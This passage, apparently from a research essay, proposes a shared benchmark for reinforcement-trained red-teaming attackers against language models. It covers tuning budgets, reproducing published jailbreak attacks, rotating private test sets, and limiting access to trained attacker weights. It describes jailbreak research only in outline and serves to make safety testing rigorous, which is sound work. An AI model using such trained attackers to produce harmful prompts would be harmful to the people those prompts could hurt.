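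*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the original AlgoPerf competition limited the problem. Under one set of rules, submitters stated a range of settings in advance, and the organisers tried five combinations for each task, repeating the search with five seeds. Under the other, submitters got no outside tuning, and any time their program spent adjusting itself counted towards its score.

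Similar rules would require the following compute in the small RFT design. The one-hour runs are at the upper end of RedRFT's running time, and the large runs use 768 GPU-hours, AdvGame's limit.

| Tuning rule | Training runs | Small runs | Large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | 50 | 50 GPU-hours | 38,400 GPU-hours |
| Try five settings once, then use five new seeds | 100 | 100 GPU-hours | 76,800 GPU-hours |
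| Repeat the five-setting search with every seed | 250 | 250 GPU-hours | 192,000 GPU-hours |

The 100-run version is a reasonable compromise. The new seeds remove the advantage of a setting that did well in the search by luck, but the results don't measure how much the chosen setting would vary across repeated searches.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is still not perfectly fair. A method with six sensitive settings needs a wider search than one with two, and the developers of a new method know which values to try. The maintainers could reduce the developers' advantage by asking the developers of each baseline to propose its range of settings. They should also publish every tuning result, so that readers can see whether a method works only within a narrow range.

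### Baselines must reproduce an original result

Before a reimplementation serves as a baseline, the maintainers should run it with the original target, reward and settings and compare the result with the published one. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a poor score came from a weak method or faulty code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues tested each attack under its own paper's conditions before running all 30 on the same requests against ten models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

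*Jailbreak Foundry* also shows that much of the programming can be automated. Writing the code for an attack took 28 minutes on average, and eight attacks had no official code to consult. But none of the four search strategies in the paper's classification involves training an attacker. Reproducing an RFT attack would require full training runs, so checking the code would take much longer than writing it.

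Before they start, the maintainers should choose which published result to reproduce, how many runs to average and how large a gap to accept. If the accepted gap is too small, they may reject correct code. For example, if results vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, the average of three runs will differ from the published rate by more than 10 points about one time in five, even when the code is correct and the published rate is exact.

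When a reproduction misses the published score, the maintainers should therefore investigate rather than automatically exclude the method. They should also investigate scores far above the published one. If the gap remains, they should publish the settings, the scores and the attempted repairs. The method could stay in the table with the label "not reproduced", but beating the reproduction would not count as beating the original.

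CRT would be a good first case. Its original targets were open-weight models, so a rerun wouldn't depend on a company keeping an old model online. Ideally, CRT's authors would supply the numbers behind their published curves.

### Objections to a standard test

Researchers can overfit to any fixed test by adjusting a method until its public score improves. AlgoPerf's first competition used held-out variants of its tasks, and a submission that failed a variant lost its score on the original task. The maintainers of an RFT benchmark could similarly keep some requests and a target private, replace them every year, and run the final evaluation themselves.

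The Amazon Nova AI Challenge is an example of a changing test, because the defending teams adapted to known attacks between tournaments. *RedTWIZ* (2025) is one attacking team's account of the three tournaments. The team expanded its system from four attack strategies to seven and added automatic planning, but its reported result fell from 27.83% in the first tournament to 12.29% in the third. The defenders may have improved faster than the attacker, but these numbers can't show it, and the team may have calculated the two figures differently.

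A benchmark that rotates its tests needs a way to compare scores from different tests. The maintainers could keep several old attackers and run them on every new test. If all their scores fell by about 10 points, the new test would probably be harder. This would give only a rough adjustment, because the old attackers might depend on weaknesses that newer targets no longer have.

Targets will become obsolete, so the benchmark needs numbered versions that allow them to be replaced. For its 2026 results, AlgoPerf added a language-modelling task, moved to newer hardware and changed its time limits. Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran the old baseline and an earlier winning submission under the new conditions, so both have results in both versions. An RFT benchmark could replace one of its two targets at a time. With five methods and five seeds, each replacement would require 25 new training runs.

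Cost is a more serious obstacle. Scoring the 18 submissions to the first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, or roughly 394,000 GPU-hours. Few academic groups could pay for that. A common benchmark could have a small track with RedRFT-sized models, which almost anyone could enter, and a large track that tests a few methods against modern targets with safety training.

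Choosing the large-track entrants by their small-track scores would save the most money but could select the wrong methods. CRT's success against GPT-2 did not carry over to Gemma, for example, and another method might fail against GPT-2 but succeed against Gemma. The large track should therefore reserve some places for methods designed for difficult targets.

Standardisation could also discourage the discoveries that make red teaming useful. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed test sets help with comparison but argues that a red-teaming system should also find new failures. Its evaluation generates prompts during the run, measures how far they are from known attacks, and has experts check a sample for false positives.

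An RFT benchmark could include a similar task in which attackers choose their own topics, and report those results separately from results on assigned requests. Experts would still have to decide whether an unusual prompt reveals a new weakness or merely rewords an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red teaming only aims to show that a failure exists. Researchers shouldn't need a benchmark score to publish such a failure.

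The risk of misuse limits how open the benchmark can be. A trained attacker can produce new harmful prompts on demand, so publishing its weights is riskier than publishing a few examples. Tava withheld the attacks, responses and trained weights, used no production systems as targets, and restricted the program's network access. The second test set excluded chemical and biological requests.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the judge's decisions. MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium behind AlgoPerf, made a similar trade-off when it removed the names of the tested systems from its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results. Removing the names protects the companies, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

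Controlled access would be a better compromise for RFT. The maintainers could publish the training code, settings and numerical logs, and let approved researchers examine the prompts, responses and weights on a secure system. Restricting access to small attacker models would offer little protection, because anyone with the public code could train a similar one in about an hour. It would matter more for large attacker models, which take far more computation to replace.

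### Who could maintain it?

MLCommons is the most obvious candidate because it has experience with both halves of the problem, through AlgoPerf and a jailbreak benchmark based on its AILuminate safety tests. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the jailbreak benchmark compares a system's safety under ordinary use with its safety under attack. It measures safety under ordinary use with 1,200 public prompts in 12 risk categories.

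The jailbreak benchmark cannot yet rank RFT methods. It measures how well systems resist attacks, not how well training methods produce attackers. MLCommons also labels version 0.5 a draft. Adding RFT would require a training program, budget rules and a secure place to run submissions.

Independence is also a concern. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia alongside Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven in the working group behind AILuminate. Companies in that group could supply targets, attack methods or both, as Microsoft's AdvGRPO shows. AlgoPerf has a similar conflict, since members of its working group wrote some of the submissions in the 2026 ranking.

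Dividing the work would reduce these conflicts. Zheng and colleagues, or another university group, could maintain the small track, since RedRFT already supplies much of the code. MLCommons could manage versions and pay for the large track. A separate panel with no submissions in that round should hold the private requests, choose the final judge and oversee the human labels. The panel would need stable funding because private tests and ageing targets require work every year.
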